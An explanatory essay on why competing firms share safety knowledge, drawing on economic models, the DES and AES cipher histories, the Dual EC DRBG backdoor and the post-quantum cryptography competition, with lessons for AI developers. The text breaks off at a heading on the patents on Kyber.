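# Sharing of safety knowledge among competitors in aviation, cryptography and software security, and what carries over to AI developers

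## Why a firm would share safety knowledge with a rival

Competing companies sometimes share knowledge that makes their products safer. Airlines pool reports of near misses, software makers warn one another about security holes, and cryptographers publish their ciphers so that competitors can try to break them. In September 2026, whether to share such knowledge became an active question for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as precedent for working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

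Whether the precedent applies to AI developers depends on what they would be sharing. An airline that reports a confusing runway sign reveals almost nothing that helps a competitor sell tickets, but an AI developer that explains how it trains a model to follow instructions reliably may be giving away part of its product.

### Methods, flaws and incident records

Safety knowledge is anything a firm knows that would make a rival's product safer, and it comes in three kinds. A safety method is a design, technique or device that prevents harm. The seat belt is one, and an AI counterpart would be a technique for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A flaw is a specific weakness in a product that can cause harm or that an attacker can exploit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions a typical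 one, a brake caliper problem that could lengthen stopping distances and led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles. An incident record is a report or data trace of something that went wrong or nearly did, such as a taxi company's log of its drivers' near-collisions.

A rival carmaker can use a seat belt design almost unchanged. News of the caliper problem helps only a carmaker that uses the same part or has made the same mistake. A single entry in the taxi log helps hardly anyone until somebody reads it alongside thousands of others.

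Aviation, software and cryptography each have a way to share the kind of knowledge they most need to share. Cryptographers share methods through open standards competitions, in which teams publicly submit designs and try to break each other's, and a standards body adopts the design that holds up. Software makers share knowledge of flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the makers of the affected products, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Airlines pool de-identified incident records, which are stripped of anything that shows which person or company they came from.

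### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is available to everybody, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Safety knowledge easily meets the second condition, since one carmaker's use of the seat belt takes nothing away from another's. It meets the first only once its owner releases it. While a firm keeps a method secret, the method is what economists call a club good, because many could use it at once but the owner can exclude them. A firm that shares therefore turns a club good into a public one, usually at its own expense.

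That expense encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from what others share or pay for without contributing. If each AI developer expects the others to fund safety research, all of them fund too little. Blomquist and colleagues add that a strong expectation of sharing can itself discourage private research, because a company would have to pay for it and then hand over the results.

Some safety methods are best-shot public goods, whose supply for everyone depends on the most successful contributor. If nine laboratories fail to find a reliable way of aligning a model and the tenth succeeds, all ten could in principle use it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, might work like this, and conclude that funders should concentrate resources on a few key problems and make sure the solutions spread. They contrast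 such goods with those that depend on everyone's combined effort and those that depend on the weakest participant. Incident records seem closer to combined effort, since the pattern behind a rare failure appears only when many firms' records are compared. Dealing with flaws depends on both the best and the weakest participant, since one finder is enough to discover a flaw, but the vendor that is slowest to fix it leaves its own users exposed however quickly the others act.

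A single discovery can protect everyone only if rivals get permission to use the method and enough detail to do so, and if it then works in their products. A seat belt can be fitted to most cars, but an alignment technique tuned to one company's training process might do much less in another's.

### A rule for one firm's decision

A simple inequality puts the incentives together. A firm that cares only about its own profit should share a piece of safety knowledge if

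**Δp × (L − G) + R > A + c**

where

- **Δp** is the fall in the rival's accident probability once it has the knowledge;
- **L** is what the sharer loses when the rival has an accident. Much of it is shared-reputation loss, the harm one firm suffers when a rival's accident frightens customers or regulators away from the whole industry;
- **G** is what the sharer gains from customers who leave the rival after the accident and switch to it;
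- **R** is what the sharer earns by sharing: credit, reciprocity, or wide adoption of its own design;
- **A** is the competitive advantage it gives up;
- **c** is the legal and practical cost of sharing, from lawyers' fees to engineers' time.

The first term is the sharer's expected saving. An accident at the rival costs the sharer L but also brings it G, for a net cost of L − G. Knowledge that lowers the probability of an accident by Δp therefore saves the sharer Δp(L − G) on average.

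Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a technique would cut the rival's accident probability by 0.04 if the rival could get it working, and the chance of that is 50%, so Δp is 0.02. A rival's accident would cost the sharer $500 million in lost confidence and bring it $100 million from new customers, a net loss of $400 million. Credit and goodwill are worth $1 million, the advantage given up is worth $5 million, and the lawyers and engineers cost $1 million. The left side is 0.02 × $400 million + $1 million = $9 million and the right side is $5 million + $1 million = $6 million, so the firm should share.

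| Invented case | Left side ($ million) | Right side ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 9 | 6 | Share |
| Advantage given up rises to $50 million | 9 | 51 | Withhold |
| Technique half as effective (Δp = 0.01) | 5 | 6 | Withhold |
| Gain from switching customers rises to $600 million | −1 | 6 | Withhold |

With A at $50 million, sharing would pay only if Δp exceeded 0.125, and few single techniques are likely to reduce the chance of an accident by that much. In the last row, G is larger than L, so the firm profits from its rival's accidents, and a more effective technique gives it more reason to keep quiet. Researchers can measure which of the two is larger after an air crash, but for AI developers it is mostly guesswork.

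Airlines and AI developers probably differ most in the size of A. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox": research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, so a firm that shares a safety advance also shares some capability. They regard incident response protocols, tools for detecting harmful content and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separable from capability, and alignment research and reliability improvements as tightly coupled to it. They place evaluation frameworks in both groups, depending on how sophisticated the frameworks are. On this reasoning, Lehane's precedent looks good for incident records and many flaws, where A is small, but doubtful for alignment methods, where A could outweigh everything else.

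The inequality counts only the firm's own gains and losses, but a failed brake can also injure a pedestrian who never bought the car. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing such harm, because the people harmed are not customers and the company does not bear the full cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result with a model of the AI supply chain, in which the company that supplies the underlying language model may spend too little on safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit. The same gap affects sharing. If the rival's accident in the second row of the table would do $3 billion of damage to society, sharing would prevent $60 million of expected damage. The firm still withholds its knowledge to keep the $50 million advantage, most of which only moves from one company to another.

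The other qualification, by contrast, makes sharing more likely. Companies consist of people, many of whom care whether their products hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers for the sake of analysis, but they do not find this plausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The inequality is best read as a pessimistic case. Sharing should be easy where the inequality favours it, but elsewhere firms need a motive other than profit.

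Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help competing AI companies cooperate, and most of them match a term in the inequality. A large shared downside, meaning everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates, resembles a high L. Low exposure, meaning a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't, resembles a low A. A large shared upside and high trust both affect R, since a firm that doubts its rivals will reciprocate should put little weight on reciprocity. The fifth condition, that a company gains little by taking without giving back, has no matching term because the inequality describes only one firm's decision. Representing it requires a model of two firms reacting to each other.

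### What the formal models add

Economists built such models in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to join Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry groups for exchanging information about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms, each with one set of data to protect. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes, and each chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. If a firm shares, some fraction of its security spending also protects the other firm, at no cost to the firm that shares.

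They also assume that a firm's loss from a breach is the same whether or not its rival suffers one, and that neither firm's profits depend on the other's breaches, so L and G in the inequality are both zero. They chose these assumptions because a firm that gains from its rival's breaches has an obvious reason not to share, and they wanted to look for subtler obstacles.

Suppose first that an outside body can force both firms to share. Each firm then spends less on security, or at least no more, because its partner's work replaces some of its own. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of security work from the partner protects a firm as well as a dollar's worth of its own. Take two identical firms that would each spend $10 million alone, again an invented figure, and make each share half of its work. Each now spends about $6.7 million and receives about $3.3 million worth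 of work from the other, so both are as secure as before for a third less money.

When shared information is an imperfect substitute for a firm's own spending, sharing can make the firm more or less secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because the money it saves outweighs the extra risk. Its customers might disagree, since the model counts only the firm's own losses. The firms also spend less than would minimize their combined costs, because neither takes account of the protection its spending gives the other.

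The arrangement doesn't last if the firms can choose how much to share. If one of the two firms spending $6.7 million each openly stops sharing while the other continues, the firm that no longer receives anything goes back to spending $10 million. The defector still benefits from half of that spending, so it can cut its own to $5 million, saving about $1.7 million. The other firm gains nothing by sharing, so the slightest cost or irritation is enough to make it stop too, and both return to spending $10 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without extra incentives the equilibrium is no sharing at all.

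In this model, sharing hurts a firm because its partner, now better protected, does less security work of its own and so has less to share in return. Reciprocity, the R in the inequality, is therefore negative at the margin. The model includes no direct harm from sharing, such as lost customers or trade secrets.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing club charge each member for the losses other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to those members' expected losses if everyone behaved ideally. Each member then bears its rivals' losses as if they were its own, which amounts to creating a large L by contract. The scheme works in theory, but the club would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, and no real club is likely to know that much. As evidence of what happened without such payments, they cite a 2002 survey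 in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said they notified an ISAC. This fits the model, but embarrassment could also explain it.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring customers back into the model. Two firms sell competing but not identical products. Each firm first chooses how much to spend on security and how much to share, then sets its price. Sharing carries a risk of leaks, which drive customers away. Firms worried about this at the time. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing the firm's vulnerability information to third parties, and cut ties with it. When a leak happens in the model, the firm loses both its loyal customers and those willing to switch,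 while the rival gains only the switchers.

Gal-Or and Ghose, by contrast, assume that sharing raises demand. When one firm shares what it has learned, customers become more confident in the other firm's security and buy more from it. Under that assumption, when one firm shares more or spends more on security, its rival does more of both, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model firms spend less on security when a partner shares.

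A firm can benefit from making its rival more attractive to customers, because a rival with stronger demand raises its price, which leaves room for the sharer to raise its own. This benefit is largest where products are close substitutes and price competition is fierce, so Gal-Or and Ghose predict more sharing in more competitive industries. In the inequality, A can therefore fall below zero. Part of the firms' gain comes from customers paying higher prices, but in the model society is still better off with sharing than without it, provided the firms do not go on to fix prices together.

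These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If sharing lowers overall demand, perhaps because news of flaws alarms buyers more than cooperation reassures them, neither firm shares anything. The finding that firms share some information but not all of it is also nearly an assumption, because Gal-Or and Ghose stipulate that the demand benefit is larger than the leakage cost when neither firm shares and smaller than that cost when both share everything.

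One of Gal-Or and Ghose's extensions may matter more for AI than their main model. In the main model, a firm's security costs do not depend on how much it sells. In the extension, they grow with sales, so shared knowledge makes each unit cheaper for the rival to supply. The rival can then cut its price, which weakens the incentive to share. If the effect is strong enough, each firm responds to the other's sharing by sharing less, much as Gordon and colleagues would predict. Running a filter on every request sent to an AI model is a cost of this type. A developer that showed a competitor how to run such a filter at half the cost would make the competitor's product both safer and cheaper to supply.

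## From a closed cipher standard to an open competition: DES and AES

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret string of bits, can read it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects Wi-Fi networks and much other internet traffic, came from an open competition among 15 teams. Its predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), came from one company, IBM. The DES designers knew of a powerful way to break ciphers and kept it secret until others discovered it about sixteen years later.

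### What IBM's designers knew

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's team designed a cipher with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted the cipher in 1977. The Bureau published the complete algorithm, but nobody published the reasons behind its design.

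Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, finally gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He disclosed that the design team knew by 1974 of the technique now called differential cryptanalysis, which IBM internally called the "T attack".

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds per block. Each round mixes half of the block with key bits and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. An attacker who knows the message but not the key almost immediately becomes unable to work out the block's intermediate values, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

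Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following two messages and tracking only the difference between them. The cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, which leaves the difference unchanged whatever the key is. Only the S-boxes make the difference uncertain, and even there the attacker can make a good guess. For example, when two inputs to the first S-box differ in the pattern 110100, their outputs differ in the pattern 0010 for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread over all 16 output patterns would give only 2.

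The attacker chains likely outcomes from round to round to predict the difference that should appear near the end, then gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages with the chosen starting difference. Each pair that comes out as predicted is consistent with only some values of certain key bits. Across these pairs, the correct value recurs more often than the wrong ones, which turn up more or less at random.

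IBM defended DES by making long chains improbable. The designers chose S-boxes in which no input difference leads to the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and arranged the shuffling between rounds so that a difference in one S-box spreads to others. The attacker's best remaining pattern survives two rounds with probability 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attack on full DES needs the pattern to hold six times in a row, for 12 rounds, so it succeeds about once in 234⁶ tries, or roughly 160 trillion. By Coppersmith's account, the attack's rediscoverers estimated that they would need the same number of chosen messages.

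### Sixteen years of silence

Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the technique in work they began in 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, presented in 1990, Biham and Shamir (1991) broke a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but only in theory, because it required more than a thousand terabytes of chosen text, which no attacker could plausibly get a bank's machine to encrypt. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) showed that other designers' ciphers were much weaker against the technique.

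| Cipher | Designer | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| DES, all 16 rounds | IBM | More than 100 trillion chosen messages |
| Khafre, 16 rounds | Ralph Merkle | About 1,500 encryptions, within about an hour on a PC |
| FEAL-8 | NTT, the Japanese telephone company | About 128 chosen messages |
| GDES, a faster variant of DES | Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl | Six encryptions, in under 0.2 seconds |

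FEAL shows what it was like to design a cipher without knowing what IBM knew. The first version had four rounds, and the cryptographer Bert den Boer broke it. NTT's designers doubled the number of rounds to eight. NTT had described both versions as better than DES in several respects. Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, then found the key to the eight-round version in under two minutes on a personal computer, using 2,000 chosen messages. The designers responded with a version that could have any even number of rounds and another with a longer key, but the attack was still faster than trying every key for up to 31 rounds.

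Copying DES protected a rival only if the copy was exact. Biham and Shamir found that DES with randomly chosen S-boxes is very easy to break, and that reordering the eight existing S-boxes can cut the number of chosen messages an attack needs about 500-fold. IBM had in effect released a safety method without the knowledge needed to adapt it. A rival who wanted to build a faster cipher had to guess which features of DES mattered. Outsiders recovered several of the design rules by reverse engineering, but not the attack that was the reason for them.

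The silence also lost DES some trust, because many people suspected that NSA had hidden a trap door in the S-boxes that nobody would explain. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to end that speculation, and the evidence supports him on the S-boxes, since an attack that outsiders invented confirmed that they were unusually strong. He had already told Biham and Shamir about the team's secret shortly before their book went to press. When they asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, he refused to answer.

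Coppersmith writes that after discussions between IBM and NSA, "it was decided" that publishing the design rules would reveal the attack and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Commercial rivalry had little to do with the decision to withhold them. In the previous section's inequality, the advantage given up, A, would have belonged mainly to the US government.

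There is a fair case for that decision. The attack worked on many ciphers, so publishing it would have shown foreign governments which of their ciphers to replace, and shown criminals how to read messages encrypted with any vulnerable cipher still in use. DES users were protected in the meantime. Publishing would also have had little immediate benefit, because in 1974 there were few cryptographers outside government and few commercial ciphers to improve.

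Silence was defensible in 1974, but by the late 1980s it was much harder to defend because it mostly kept the knowledge from people trying to build secure products. Companies such as NTT were designing ciphers and needed it, and the secret was getting out anyway. Den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988, and Sean Murphy published an attack of this kind on FEAL in 1990.

Secrecy may also have kept the insiders from learning more. Within about three years of Biham and Shamir's first presentation, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needs less data against DES. Coppersmith acknowledges that a stricter design rule would have protected DES better against it and that the team, as far as he remembers, had no such rule. With an open literature, someone might have found Matsui's attack a decade sooner, when it could have influenced more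 designs, but that is a guess.

### How NIST ran the AES competition

By the 1990s the urgent problem with DES was its short key. In 1997, thousands of networked computers found a DES key by trial and error in 96 days, and the next year a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours. Smid, who was in charge of developing the replacement at NIST, recounts both searches in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021).

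The US government had already tried a closed approach to a stronger cipher. In 1993 it announced SKIPJACK, a classified NSA design built into a chip that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined the cipher at the government's request and reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but they persuaded few people. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery scheme, and demand for the products stayed small. NIST concluded that it would need to involve outsiders in the next standard from the beginning.

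NIST published draft requirements in January 1997 and asked for public comment. At a workshop in April, participants settled the key length, which had been disputed in DES for twenty years. In September NIST issued the formal call for a cipher that handled 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Security was the most important criterion, ahead of cost (which included licence fees, speed and memory) and practical qualities such as simplicity. Each entrant had to submit a full specification, working source code and its own analysis of how the cipher stood up to known attacks.

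NIST also wanted the winner to be free for everyone to use. According to NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, every entrant agreed in writing to charge no royalties if its cipher won, and many waived royalties whether or not they won. Someone outside the competition could still hold a patent that covered a candidate, so NIST published the candidates and asked anyone who knew of a conflict to come forward.

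NIST received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. Companies, including IBM, NTT, Deutsche Telekom and RSA Laboratories (the research arm of a security firm), entered eight of the 15. Biham and Coppersmith, who were on different sides of the DES story, both took part. Biham helped design Serpent, and Coppersmith worked on IBM's entry, MARS, according to *AES*, a 2014 web page that lists the designers of every candidate.

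NSA did not enter the competition. Berson (2020) writes in *The AES Project* that some of its staff badly wanted to, but the agency was advising NIST on the candidates, and competing as well would have destroyed trust in the result. Its advisory role also meant that if NSA had found a weakness by a classified method, NIST might have had to reject a candidate without being able to say why. Smid says the two agencies discussed this, found no good solution, and went ahead hoping it would not happen. It didn't, so the competition stayed open partly through luck.

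### Rivals as testers

The 15 teams presented their ciphers in August 1998 in Ventura, California, to about 200 cryptographers. Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, was broken during its presentation. Berson credits the break to Richard Schroeppel, who was in the audience and had his own candidate, the Hasty Pudding Cipher. The written attack that followed had several authors from competing teams, including Biham and Lars Knudsen of Serpent and Bruce Schneier and Niels Ferguson of Twofish.

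This attack was too impractical for a criminal to use. One version needed about 2⁶⁴ chosen messages, over 100,000 times as many as Biham and Shamir needed against DES. It still eliminated MAGENTA, because the contest required strength in proportion to key length, and a cipher with a theoretical weakness may prove much weaker after further study. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists four other candidates with major attacks or weaknesses. NIST verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97 and a weakness in Schroeppel's cipher.

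In March 1999, 180 researchers met in Rome to compare results, and NIST asked them which candidates should go forward. Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 77 yes votes and one no, while MAGENTA received one yes and 84 no votes. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but the five ciphers with the best scores were the finalists it announced that August: MARS, RC6 (from RSA Laboratories), Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

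The teams met again in New York in April 2000. On a panel of finalists, each speaker had to say which cipher they would favour other than their own. Rijmen chose RC6, and the other four chose Rijndael on condition that it had at least 18 rounds instead of its 10 to 14. NIST selected Rijndael on 2 October 2000 without changing the number of rounds. Smid says its consistently good performance on everything from large computers to smart cards was a significant factor. The final standard appeared in November 2001, nearly five years after the first announcement.

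Smid recalls that NIST had no money for outside research and might not have had the staff to analyse every candidate itself. The contest produced this scrutiny because it gave each team a reason to publish the flaws it found in rivals' ciphers. Competition usually discourages such sharing. In an ordinary market, a firm may keep quiet about a competitor's flaw for the sake of G, the customers it would win after an accident. But an AES team gained from a rival's flaw only by announcing it before NIST made its choice.

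The scrutiny was uneven, though. Nechvatal and colleagues note that some candidates attracted no comments on their security. A cipher with no published attacks might have been strong, or it might have been too dull or too obviously slow to attract study. Cutting the field to five for the second round helped by concentrating attention. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, count 37 papers submitted for the New York meeting and 136 further sets of comments in that round.

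### Why companies gave their ciphers away

A company gave up little competitive advantage, A, by publishing its cipher, because careful buyers would distrust a secret one. As NIST said when it announced the winner, "there is no simple way to determine if an algorithm is secure." The best evidence that a cipher is secure is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and they can't try properly until they have seen it. SKIPJACK had shown that customers would not accept even an expert panel's assurance that a secret cipher was secure.

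Companies in this market also earned their money from products, which had to use the same cipher to exchange encrypted data. When some participants proposed that NIST pick several winners for safety, vendors objected that customers would expect them to build in every one, which would raise costs and expose them to more patent claims. Most participants in New York wanted a single standard. A firm whose cipher lost could still use the winner in its products for free.

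US government purchasing added to the appeal, but its effect was limited because NIST could not make agencies use its standards, and for many years they could opt out. Approval mattered in the private sector because a bank that used a government-approved cipher could show it had taken due care of its data.

Prestige was another incentive, though Smid's team worried that "fame, honor, and published papers rather than dollars" would not attract enough entries. Berson, a former president of the cryptographers' international research association, thinks the teams came for the fun of the chase and the indirect benefits of winning. He points out that the winners went on to academic promotion, further prizes and leading roles in security companies. This is an insider's opinion, and it explains the academics' entries better than IBM's. A company probably cared more about having a trustworthy common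 standard and a reputation for being able to design one.

The rules also meant that teams gave up little by entering. A team promised to give up royalties only if it won, which was also when it would gain the most credit. The reward R in the inequality was therefore large exactly when the team had to give something up. Few firms that share safety knowledge get terms this good, and a trusted outside body was needed to offer them.

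### What the standard was worth

AES was adopted quickly by the standards of cryptography. NIST's *AES Development* counts more than 5,700 validated implementations by 2020, while Smid puts the DES total at fewer than 700 over thirty years. In 2003 NSA approved AES for classified information, including top secret material if the longer keys were used.

NIST commissioned a study to estimate the dollar value of AES. In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) surveyed makers and users of encryption about what they would have done without AES, and estimated the costs AES had saved them. Only 74 of the 169 respondents gave answers precise enough to convert directly into dollars. The researchers extrapolated from those to all 169, and then to the parts of the US economy in which more than ten respondents worked.

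| Basis of the estimate | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar NIST spent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents with usable figures | $844.5 million (valued as of 1996) | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.8 billion (valued as of 2017) | $70 |
| Selected sectors of the US economy | $250 billion (valued as of 2017) | $1,976 |

The middle estimate is $8.9 billion in benefits against $127 million in costs, as Schneier (2019) noted in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. The largest estimate, more than 28 times the middle one, is the least reliable because it assumes that the organisations that answered a difficult survey resemble those that did not. All three estimates depend on people's guesses about what two decades without AES would have been like. The costs include only NIST's spending, not the unpaid work of the 15 teams and everyone who attacked their ciphers. Even if the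 smallest estimate is several times too high, the programme paid for itself.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about sharing. It estimates the value of having AES over not having it, without comparing an open competition to other ways of picking a good cipher. A closed process that produced an equally strong and trusted standard would have scored just as well.

### Dual EC DRBG, a standard without a contest

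NIST reused the competition format for later standards, including a contest for cryptography that can resist quantum computers, in which broken candidates and patent disputes caused more trouble. It did not choose every standard through a competition. In 2006 it approved four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys, including Dual EC DRBG, which came from NSA and was approved without a contest against rival designs.

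The generator keeps a secret internal number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator outputs most of the bits of one coordinate of s × Q and takes its next internal number from s × P. Computing s from s × Q is infeasible. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, that person can take an output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each resulting point by d. Since d × (s × Q) = s × P, the correct guess gives the next internal number, and from it all later output and any keys made from that output.

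The standard did not explain how NSA had chosen Q. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Ferguson had helped design Twofish and break MAGENTA. NIST left the generator in place for another six years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA had engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator that month and announced its removal in 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid RSA, whose laboratory had entered RC6 in the AES contest, $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

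NIST had published Dual EC in draft and invited comments, much as it did with AES. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed in 2006 that its output was measurably less than random. So publishing a design for comment is not enough to keep a bad one out. In the AES contest, 14 other teams would have had a reason to object to an unexplained constant until NIST dealt with it. Nobody had a competing entry that would gain from removing Dual EC, and a company that distrusted it could quietly use one of the other three generators.

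This comparison can't isolate the effect of the contest rules, because NSA chose not to enter a design of its own for AES, and that restraint may have protected AES as much as the rules did. Still, NIST dropped MAGENTA a year after Schroeppel's objection, while removing Dual EC took more than six years and a leak of classified documents.

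## The post-quantum competition: broken candidates and patents

AES encrypts a message once both sides have the same key. They usually agree on that key with public-key cryptography, in which each side keeps one key secret and publishes a related one. Similar mathematics lets a website prove its identity with a digital signature. The older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers or solve a related problem called the discrete logarithm. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do both quickly.

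Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. But a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one exists, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes many years. In December 2016 NIST therefore asked for public-key methods that would resist quantum computers. It ran another open competition, much like the one for AES, though this one went less smoothly.

### From 82 submissions to the first standards

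NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69. It cut these to 26 in 2019, and to seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020 (Regenscheid, 2023, *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes*). In July 2022 it picked four winners and kept four other candidates under study. It released the first three standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024), and in March 2025 it chose a fifth method, HQC, from the candidates under study.

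| Standard | Name in the contest | Purpose | Mathematical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 (ML-KEM) | Kyber | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices |
| FIPS 204 (ML-DSA) | Dilithium | Signatures | Structured lattices |
| FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA) | SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions |
| Still to come | Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices |
| Still to come | HQC | Agreeing on keys | Error-correcting codes |

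A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break ML-KEM, an attacker has to solve a large set of linear equations in which every answer is slightly wrong, which can be restated as a lattice problem. In a structured lattice, the equations follow a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. HQC is a backup if attackers learn to break lattice-based encryption. In *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in about two years.

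NIST also wanted more variety in signatures, so in 2022 it called for further designs. It advanced 14 of them to a second round and, in May 2026, nine to a third, as announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*. One of the nine, HAWK, was withdrawn in July after an AI model found an attack on it. The next conference is due in the first half of 2027, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026).

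### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists in the main contest. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a valid signature is a solution to them. Such equations are normally very hard to solve, but the signer knows a hidden set of inputs for which every equation equals zero, and can use it to find solutions. Ding and Schmidt started from an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), and nested a second hidden set inside the first to make it more efficient.

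Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, found that an attacker could exploit the nesting. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), he picks a random input and derives extra linear equations from it. About one time in 16, a member of the inner hidden set satisfies them all. The extra equations reduce the problem from 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns to 64 in 32 unknowns, which a computer can solve because there are twice as many equations as unknowns. For the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission, the attack took 53 hours on average. Rainbow's team had since enlarged those parameters slightly, but the attack was faster than the previous best attack on every version. NIST dropped Rainbow that summer.

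There had been a warning in 2020, when Beullens described Rainbow in a simpler form and found new attacks on it. He estimated that, against the smallest third-round version, they needed about a millionth of the computation that earlier attacks did.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was broken more suddenly. It was based on a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Each side's secret is a walk from one elliptic curve to another. In the smallest version, one side takes 137 steps, with three choices at each step. Everyone can see where the walk starts and ends, but there are about 3¹³⁷ possible routes. To combine their walks into a shared key, the two sides must also publish where each walk sends certain points on the starting curve.

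In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to turn those extra points into a test for a single step of the walk. The attacker guesses a step, combines two curves into one two-dimensional object, and checks whether a certain map splits it into two curves again. In practice that happens only if the guess is right, so the attacker can recover the walk step by step with a few hundred tests. Castryck and Decru's first program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. They published it on 30 July 2022, less than four weeks after NIST promoted SIKE to a fourth round.

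Rainbow had been public for 17 years and SIKE's underlying design for 11 when they were broken, so a method's age is a poor guide to its safety. Jao told Ars Technica that the mathematics behind the attack on SIKE was old and that somebody could have noticed it at any time. But noticing it required knowing both this branch of cryptography and a fairly obscure theorem in geometry, and few people knew both. Rainbow's history suggests that it is more useful to look at whether researchers are still reducing the computation needed for the best attack. A method deserves more trust when people from several fields have tried to reduce that computation and it has stopped falling. SIKE might still have passed this test, because the computation needed to attack its actual parameters had barely changed before it was broken.

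Some of the people who broke these schemes later helped build their successors. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists Beullens with Ding and Schmidt among the submitters of UOV, which survived the attack on Rainbow. Damien Robert, who generalised the SIKE attack, and Luciano Maino, who independently found an attack with Chloe Martindale, are on the team behind SQIsign. That scheme also uses walks between curves but does not publish the extra points that made SIKE breakable, and its designers have used the attack's mathematics to make it faster.

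### The patents on Kyber

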